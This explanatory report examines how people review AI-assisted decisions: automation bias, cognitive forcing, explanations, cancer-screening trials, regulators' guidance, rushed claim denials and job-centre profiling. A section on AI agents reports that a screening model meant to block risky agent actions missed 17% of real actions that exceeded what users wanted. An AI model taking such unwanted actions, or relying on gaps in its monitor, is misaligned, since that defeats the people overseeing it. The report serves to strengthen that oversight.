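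The stakes also affect how often people ask for advice. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. When advice was available, they also gave more correct answers if money was at stake. People may therefore use the button least for the decisions that matter most. That is good if the tool is poor, but they miss useful advice if it is better than they are.

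### The tool as a second reader

The teacher can also mark the essay alone while the software compares her mark with its own. If the two are within, say, five points, the software shows her nothing and her mark stands. Since 66 and 58 are eight points apart, she gets an alert and looks again.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied an arrangement of this kind in Germany, where two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. If a radiologist using the software clears a scan that it rates as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area. The radiologist must then accept or reject the alert.

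At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times and rejected it 1,156 times, so they did not routinely change their assessments to match it. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every eleven alerts shown. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net scans and 30 seconds for scans the software had left unclassified. Safety-net scans were so few that they added little to the total workload.

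Some of the 204 cancers might have been found anyway, because another radiologist also read the scans. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with the software, but the radiologists chose when to use it, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Not every first reading was independent of the software, because it tagged more than half of all scans as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before reading.

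A second reader adds work only when the person and the tool disagree, so it suits large caseloads. It gives no protection when both make the same mistake. If the essay deserves 66 but the teacher gives it 59 and the tool gives it 58, she gets no alert. She may also read less carefully once she expects the tool to catch her mistakes, and she may come to treat each alert as a correction.

One remedy for routine switching is to send the disagreement to someone else. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A school could similarly send the essay to a second teacher without showing her either mark.

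### Steps that force people to think

Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion, or showing the suggestion only when they request it, adds a step that makes them think before they accept it. Both are forms of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 paid online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Each participant used two designs, drawn at random from these six and three others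 that the researchers did not report on:

- no AI
- the suggestion and an explanation, shown at once
- the same, with a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain
- the suggestion and explanation on request
- judge-first order
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion appeared

The last three were the forcing designs. The results for picking the right ingredient were as follows:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
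|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than participants who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over simply delaying the suggestion.

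Forcing helped when the AI was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, presumably because people also rejected some good suggestions. If the effects were the same with other tools, forcing would improve average accuracy only when the tool was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A school with a more accurate tool would need another reason to use forcing. For example, following a wrong suggestion might do more harm than rejecting a right one, or the law might require a person to consider each case.

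Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than those that showed the suggestion immediately. When the suggestion was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A school that lets its teachers choose the design they like most may therefore end up with the one in which wrong suggestions mislead them most.

The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two groups by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both groups find the right ingredient. On the full task, which also required the best replacement, people with a high need for cognition improved from 2% to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The people who gained more were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs less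 than the simpler ones.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and listed cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice. But they cite only one study for cognitive forcing, and 20 of the 22 experiments used participants without relevant expertise. Also, 20 of the experiments had people decide before they saw the AI's advice, because researchers need a first answer to measure how far the advice changes it. Most of this research therefore provides little evidence about how people would behave if they saw the suggestion first.

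*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly for people with a low need for cognition.

One possible reason is that a pause gives people time but no new knowledge. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, argues that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do, and that correcting biases alone has had inconsistent results. A teacher who knows the treaty's history can use an extra minute to work out whether the tool is right, but a substitute teacher from another department may only become more hesitant.

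Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In marking, these might be essays near a grade boundary, including the 58.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Designers often add an explanation to the AI's suggestion, hoping that people will notice bad reasoning. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this on tasks that people and the AI could do about equally well. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve final decisions compared with showing the answer alone. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than evaluating its content.

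*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a different account, based on the effort of checking. One task in earlier research was answering questions about a passage of text. Reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation gave people no easier way to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help when checking them was much easier than doing the task.

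They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because following a drawn route is usually easier than finding one. In easy mazes, people followed wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations made people follow wrong suggestions less often, especially when the explanations were easier to understand. Larger payments for correct answers also made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, unlike the bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The results suggest that people skip checks partly because checking takes too much effort, which a designer can reduce.

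For the essay, the tool might explain its 58 in either of these ways:

- "The essay relies on assertion where evidence is needed."
- "The third paragraph of section two claims that the treaty caused the war, and cites nothing."

To check the general comment, the teacher has to read the essay, which takes five minutes. Checking the specific comment takes her perhaps 20 seconds. In the earlier example, the tool gets 2% of marks wrong, and each undetected error later takes up an hour of the teacher's time. A five-minute check was not worth her time, but a 20-second check would be if it caught more than about 28% of the errors.

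It might not catch that many, because an essay's mark is harder to check than a route through a maze. Following a route to see whether it reaches the exit settles whether the suggestion is right. But if the teacher confirms that the third paragraph cites nothing, she still hasn't checked the mark, because the essay may still deserve 66 for the quality of everything else. A pointer also directs her only to the places the tool flagged, so it cannot help her find what the tool missed.

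### Confidence figures, evidence and withheld numbers

A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning the tool is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Even then, the teacher can't tell from the figure which suggestions are wrong. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. Raees and Papangelis list displays of the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

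Calibration is harder with language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write that these models tend to produce confident, fluent text and do not express uncertainty reliably. A school should therefore be wary of a marking tool that writes "I am 90% sure" after its mark. The school can check such figures against how often experienced teachers, marking without the tool, agree with its marks.

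A school may get more from confidence figures by using them to decide what the teacher sees than by displaying them. The software can send the essays with the lowest confidence figures to the teacher without a suggested mark, in line with the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe explanations that cover only the top answer when the tool's confidence is high and the alternatives when it is low. When confidence in an essay's mark is low, the tool could give the best case for a mark in the high 50s and the best case for one in the mid-60s.

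Pointing to evidence in the file makes checking easier, as in the second explanation of the 58. The pointer should open the passage itself, because the person would have to check a summary too. The same approach can work for longer analyses. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which researchers split an AI's data analysis into editable steps and assumptions, which helped people verify and correct it.

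The tool could also withhold its mark and show only observations. The teacher would see that section two cites no sources and that the conclusion answers a slightly different question from the one in the title. She would then have to decide how much these faults should affect the mark, without a suggested number to anchor her or an "accept" button to click.

The case for this is an inference from research on anchoring and checking, and there are reasons for caution. A list of five faults and no strengths could lower her mark as much as the number 58 could, so the tool should look for both. Withholding information can also make errors harder to find. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people were less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the complete solution.

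### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest randomised test of a person and an AI tool working together comes from breast screening in southern Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women at random to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is standard practice in Europe. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

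1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but it hid these marks at first. Radiologists had instructions to read the images and then turn the marks on.
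4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The trial therefore combined two of the arrangements above. Radiologists saw the risk score before doing their own reading and the location of any suspicious area afterwards.

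*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received the all-clear.

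The AI group needed 61,248 readings and the other group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2% in readings, though not necessarily in hours. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues did not measure the time saved but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

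Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but judging by the interval rates, only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and earlier treatment may help with these. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer.

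The clearest evidence of human judgement comes from the women whose examinations were in the top 1% of risk. The radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In the earlier analysis, 72% of the women recalled from this group had cancer. The radiologists' selectivity helped keep false alarms at about the same level as in the other group.

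There is much less evidence about low scores, where the danger is an error of omission. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score to make use of the bias it would introduce. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Taking the risk into account in this way is reasonable, but knowing the score could also make a radiologist look less carefully. The trial cannot separate these effects, because no radiologists read the AI group's scans without knowing the scores.

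The trial also did not compare different ways of showing the suggestion. It had no group in which the marks on the images were visible from the start, and none in which the AI decided alone. The improvement may have come from the marks, the scores, the second reading of high-risk scans or some combination, so the trial did not test whether it helps to judge a scan before seeing the AI's suggestion.

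The 16 radiologists worked at one site and most were very experienced. When they recalled a woman, further tests usually showed whether she had cancer, so they could learn when to trust the tool. Hernström and colleagues suggest that such learning may explain why the advantage in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial. Lång and colleagues warn that people could also come to rely too much on the tool over time. A teacher has no comparable test of whether an essay deserved 58 or 66, so she has less chance of learning when the tool is wrong.

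### Choosing an arrangement

The table below applies this evidence to four kinds of caseload. It is a starting point for a school's own tests, since no experiment has compared all of these options. Stakes are high if a wrong decision does serious harm or is hard to undo. A suggestion is easy to check if checking it takes much less time than judging the case from scratch. The suggested mark of 58 is hard to check, so it belongs in the right-hand column. Its row depends on whether the essay is term work or a final examination.

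| Stakes and caseload | Suggestion is easy to check | Suggestion is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, few cases | Judge-first order, with a link to the evidence | Judge-first order, with observations and no number |
| High stakes, many cases | Second reader, with alerts that point to the evidence | Second reader, with disagreements going to another person |
| Low stakes, few cases | Suggestion on request | Observations on request |
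| Low stakes, many cases | Suggestion first, with a link to the evidence | An openly automated result that a named person can correct |

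## Giving the decision-maker enough time, knowledge and authority

All of these arrangements depend on the decision-maker having time to read the case, enough knowledge to judge it and the freedom to disagree with the tool. Only the organisation can ensure this. For example, a school can have teachers judge each essay before they see the tool's mark, but if it gives them too many essays, they may type the first mark that comes to mind.

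### The Dutch guidance

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations. It announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Both versions group the conditions under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority addresses many of the same points as the ICO does in its criteria but pays more attention to working conditions. The draft consists largely of questions for an organisation to ask about its own process.

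Under "people", the main question is whether the reviewer can use information that the tool lacks. In one of the draft's examples, software flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than colleagues, and a reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider anything beyond the tool's data.

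"Technology and design" covers what the screen lets the reviewer do. If she could once work out a solution for one family but the screen now offers only "yes" and "no", the software has already limited her options. The authority also suggests mixing some randomly chosen people in with the cases the tool flags, so that reviewers cannot assume that everyone they see is a problem.

"Process" covers timing, workload, authority and support. In another example, a manager gets an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person. No one has ever told him how to change anything in the system, so his formal authority is of little use.

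"Governance" is about keeping responsibility with the organisation. The authority recommends testing the process with reviewers before launch, to find out how long they need and what they don't know. In *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority summarised comments on the draft. Some respondents shared Green's concerns that human review can shift blame to individual reviewers and make a system look legitimate. One respondent wanted large organisations to put a named senior person in charge of the process, and another wanted a written procedure for reviewers who doubt the tool.

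### How many cases one person can decide

Suppose a benefits officer has to decide 300 claims in a 450-minute working day. Software suggests a result for each claim, and she can accept or change it. She has

450 ÷ 300 = 1.5 minutes per claim

If it takes 12 minutes to read a claim and reach her own view, she has time for

450 ÷ 12 = 37.5 claims

She can therefore decide at most 37 claims a day, and nobody has time to consider the other 263. Deciding 37 leaves no time for breaks, phone calls to claimants or a difficult file. If those take an hour, she can decide 32.

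The result depends on the 12-minute figure, so the office has to measure it. The Dutch authority suggests working through several cases with reviewers, using made-up data if necessary. It sets no minimum time because decisions with less serious effects may need less time. The office should time reviewers without the tool's suggestion on the screen, or it may only measure how quickly they agree with the tool.

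Once the office knows its real capacity, it can do one of three things:

- **Take fewer cases.** The officer decides 37 claims a day and the rest wait. This works for a temporary backlog, but if 300 new claims arrive every day, the queue grows by 263 a day.
- **Hire more staff.** Reading 300 claims takes 3,600 minutes. Eight officers could decide 296 of them, so the office needs a ninth even before it allows for breaks.
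- **Automate some decisions openly.** If the software recommends approving 200 claims and refusing 100, the office could let it approve the 200 and have people read the possible refusals. Three officers could do that.

Automating approvals is attractive because a claimant who gets the money has little reason to want a hearing. The office still has to check a sample, because a claimant approved by mistake may later have to repay the money. It also has to meet the legal conditions for solely automated decisions.

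An office that chooses none of these will probably drift into automation without the safeguards, as the ICO thought many employers had.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, offers them a self-assessment list, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review work, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The maximum workload protects reviewers only if the organisation bases it on measured reading times, because a manager could otherwise set it too high for them to read each case properly.

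### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of a very brief review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Insurance laws in many American states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

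Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that the company does not cover. A doctor then signed off on the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Even one minute each would take 5,000 hours, so the process was evidently not designed for doctors to read the files.

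Cigna disputed the report's accuracy, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. The company has also said that PxDx is simple code-matching, not AI, and that it denies nobody care because it applies to common, relatively inexpensive tests that patients have already had. If so, the harm in each case is a bill rather than a missed treatment. That is a reason to think the decisions are less serious, but it doesn't show that a doctor considered them.

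Many of the denials may also have been correct. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, reading the file may not change the decision. But in that case the doctor's signature adds only the appearance of the medical review that the law requires.

Patients sued Cigna in California. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the six named plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

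### Job centres in Poland

Staff at Poland's job centres had more time than Cigna's doctors and formal authority to disagree with their software, but they rarely used that authority. From 2014 to 2019, the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About a third fell into the third profile, for people furthest from finding work, and most of them got no help.

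The software calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview. The counsellor could then change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors did this in 0.58% of cases. About half of the counsellors had never done it.

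One reason was lack of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. One short-staffed office handled 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, or seven to eight hours of interviews without a break.

Counsellors also had reasons to leave the profile alone. To change it, they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. The ministry could inspect the changes. The Dutch authority cites a counsellor from the pilot study who recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

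The ministry had promoted the tool as an objective and uniform replacement for clerks' subjective assessments. Clerks could still change a profile, but every change made the results less uniform. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, add that the ministry did not run the local job centres and could influence them only indirectly, for instance through legislation or the software it developed for them.

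Staff rarely made changes, even though many job centres were dissatisfied with the tool. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The 0.58% figure also doesn't measure all of the counsellors' influence, because they decided what to enter. The form listed 22 possible reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she sometimes entered "too much competition" for a homeless person. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

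Counsellors who adjusted the answers were using judgement that affected the outcome, but nobody could see it. The unemployed person did not know which answers the counsellor could choose from, could not see which one she ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile. A counsellor had to explain herself if she changed the profile openly but not if she adjusted the answers, so the ministry's controls may have led counsellors to use their judgement where it was hardest to check.

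Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018. It objected that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the tool could use. The government then abolished the profiling.

### What it costs to disagree

A reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion can say that she followed the system, but if she rejects a right one, she alone is responsible for the mistake. She also has to fill in a form when she rejects a suggestion. The risk of blame and the extra paperwork can make her accept a suggestion that she believes is wrong.

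Let *a* be the trouble she expects for accepting a wrong suggestion, *b* the trouble for rejecting a right one, and *c* the extra work of rejecting any suggestion. Rejecting it is better for her only if

chance the suggestion is wrong > (b + c) ÷ (a + b)

If both mistakes cause her the same trouble and there is no extra work, she should reject any suggestion that is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong rejection brings five times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 5, she has to be more than 83% sure that the tool is wrong before rejecting its suggestion. If the extra work of the form adds 0.5, she has to be almost 92% sure. A counsellor who thinks there is a 75% chance that the software has put someone in the wrong profile will then leave him there.

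Few people calculate like this, but the formula shows what an organisation can change. It can remove *c* by asking for the same short reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the suggestion. This slows down every case, so the organisation has to recalculate how many cases the reviewer can decide. It can reduce *b* by promising not to punish honest mistakes, and the Dutch authority wants the training to make that promise explicit. Raising *a* by penalising people for accepting wrong suggestions is riskier, because reviewers might reject good suggestions or refer every difficult case to someone else.

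The Dutch authority wants reviewers to face some consequences for wrong decisions, and it expects the organisation to check the quality of their work. It also warns that monitoring can discourage people from questioning the tool. A supervisor can reduce this conflict by checking whether the reviewer considered the evidence, and by examining accepted suggestions as well as rejected ones. In Poland, by contrast, the software warned only those who made a change.

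The formula does not account for targets. When staff have a target to meet, time spent on one case leaves less for the next. Between 2016 and 2019 Australia's "Robodebt" system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

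An organisation can influence reviewers without setting a target. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving them more time and authority would not by itself have made their decisions fairer.

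Some problems are too large to fix case by case. If a teacher notices that the marking tool gives low marks to every essay in dialogue form, correcting her own students' marks doesn't help students in other classes. The EDPS checklist therefore includes the authority to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also includes a procedure for settling disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a tool that reports high confidence.

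### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to decide the case without the tool, because otherwise they have nothing to compare its suggestion with. The Dutch authority asks organisations whether their reviewers could decide without the tool.

She also needs to know how the tool behaves, though she doesn't need to be able to build it. The authority's suggested training covers:

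- which inputs affect the result most, and how the result changes when they change
- how often the tool is wrong, and how to recognise a result that is likely to be wrong
- which groups the tool may flag more often than others
- what factors the tool leaves out, and how to get that information
- how to reject a result, and whom to ask when in doubt

For the marking tool, this could mean telling the teacher that it is unreliable on essays under 500 words and tends to reward length, so that she knows which essays to read most carefully. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not help her choose.

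The EDPS checklist goes further by including exercises based on the tool's known failures. Organisations that follow it also reconsider their review procedure whenever they update the system, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. For example, a teacher who learned in September that the tool undervalues short essays may still be correcting for that fault after the vendor fixes it in January.

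In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that assesses the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often had too little training to interpret its scores and were unsure how much weight to give them. An experienced judge may know a lot about domestic violence but not whether a "high" score means a 10% or a 60% risk.

When one person can't master both the subject and the tool, the Dutch authority suggests a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who understand the software. A school might have one member of staff who tests the marking tool and advises the others. One respondent to the Dutch consultation pointed out that managers need training too. A manager who believes the tool is nearly infallible will see every rejected suggestion as a mistake.

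### Losing the skill

A reviewer who relies on the tool may lose the ability to decide without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed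 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have got used to waiting for the tool to mark a growth and searched less actively without it. But the study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have caused the fall. For example, the centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Doctors who were more tired or hurried might also have found fewer growths.

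The results with AI support the same conclusion. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it earlier. In trials, such tools usually raise detection above the ordinary rate, so if lost skill were the only change, the tool should have made up for at least some of it. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. The study is therefore a reason to watch for skill loss, but weak evidence of its size. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect grows or whether doctors recover after a few weeks without the tool.

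Organisations can guard against the possibility that reviewers might lose their skill by having them regularly decide some cases without the tool, as both the Dutch authority and the EDPS suggest. A teacher with thirty essays could mark three of them this way, which takes only 15 minutes at five minutes each. This keeps her in practice, and if she finds it harder than she did a year ago, she learns that her skill may have declined, which the tool's suggested marks would have hidden. New teachers need more of this practice than experienced ones because they have not yet acquired the skill.

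### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing records and sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before certain steps. That person then has the same problem as the benefits officer, but the decisions arrive faster. If an agent in a school office asks a clerk for 300 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to understand, the clerk needs 600 minutes but has only 450 in the working day.

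Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of an agent's steps are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless. But someone who has just approved twenty harmless steps has little reason to read the next one closely.

Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching the work and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). This may be a better use of their attention, provided they notice a mistake before it takes effect.

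Like the benefits office, the organisation can give the agent less to do, have more people check its work, or openly let it take some steps alone. Anthropic's auto mode is a version of the last option. A second AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. In the company's own test on a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the screening missed 17%.

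Programmers can often undo a bad edit, but a step that affects a person is harder to undo and may not stand out. Suppose an agent asks a school clerk for permission to open the grades file, select students whose average is below the minimum for a scholarship, fill in a letter template and send 14 emails. Each request looks like routine office work, but 14 students will learn from those emails that they have lost their scholarships. The school should have the agent stop before sending the emails and pass the students' files to the official who decides on scholarships, and it should give that official enough time to read each file.

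## Recording reasons and answering for the decision

The system shows the same "approved" whether or not an official reads a student's file before withdrawing the scholarship. Officials therefore have to record what they did, both to show the difference and to give the student something to question.

### What a decision record holds

Suppose a university uses software to score applications for an engineering degree, and normally admits people who score 60 or more. The software gives one applicant 41 out of 100 and suggests refusing her. An admissions tutor does so. Here are two possible records of that refusal:

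| | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence read | "File reviewed" | Transcript, personal statement and both references; not the optional video |
| Suggestion, and when the tutor saw it | "System: refuse" | Refuse, 41 out of 100, software version 3.2; seen at 10:42, after the tutor entered her own view at 10:40 |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse, the same as her first view |
| Reasons | "Agreed with system" | The course assumes calculus. The transcript lists no mathematics after age 16, and neither reference mentions any. |
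| What would change the decision | – | Proof of a calculus course with a good grade |
| Decision-maker | "Admissions team" | Ruth Pearce, admissions tutor |

The poor record would fit any refused applicant, but a colleague could check the reasons in the good one against the transcript.

The times show whether the tutor formed her view before she saw the 41. The software should log them, since she may not remember the order accurately.

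*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) calls an entry like the one about calculus a "falsifier", and treats it as the minimum a decision must contain for anyone to intervene usefully. The idea draws on research into contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened instead of another. For example, an applicant who knows that calculus made the difference can send a certificate.

Good records take time. If the tutor needs 20 minutes to read a file and two more to write the record, she can finish 20 files in a 450-minute day, compared with 22 if she kept no records.

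### Reasons drafted by the tool

The university could save those two minutes by having the software draft the reasons for the tutor to approve. But the software would produce that draft whether or not she had opened the file, so the text is little evidence of what she did.

An unchanged draft barely affects the chance that the tutor read the file, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose tutors read half of the files, and approve the draft unchanged for 90% of the files they read and all of those they don't. Of every 100 files, 45 that were read and 50 that weren't then have unchanged drafts. The chance that a tutor read a file with an unchanged draft is therefore 45 ÷ 95, or 47%, compared with 50% for all files. Now suppose tutors write their own reasons, and give reasons specific to the file for 80% of the files they read and 10% of those they don't. Of every 100 files, 40 that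 were read and 5 that weren't then have specific reasons, so the chance that a tutor read a file with specific reasons is 40 ÷ 45, or 89%.

A longer explanation from the software may not help the tutor notice its mistakes either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed displays of an AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those trials the advice was right. So a record that the tutor departed from the suggestion is no more proof of good judgement than a record that she agreed with it.

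Software can still help with the writing. The tutor could note the missing calculus herself and let a language model turn her notes into a polite letter. She should keep the notes with the letter and check that the model has not added reasons she didn't have.

### Whether having to answer for a decision reduces errors

If the tutor knows she may be asked to defend a refusal, she has a reason to read the file more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this effect in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight like those in Skitka's NASA experiments. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which part they would have to justify.

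Students made fewer errors from automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for how fast they responded or how well they followed the moving target. An admissions office that asks tutors to explain only why they are behind schedule is therefore unlikely to reduce these errors.

In Skitka's other experiment, telling students to verify every instruction made no difference. Having to justify a result later may work better than an order to check, because it gives people a reason of their own to check. But these were students in a laboratory, who could check against gauges that were always correct, whereas an admissions tutor has no comparable way to find out which applicants would have done well.

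Professional pilots reacted differently. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a simulator, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying, so an extra reminder may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. In research that Macnamara cites, by contrast, people who felt more responsible relied more on an algorithm.

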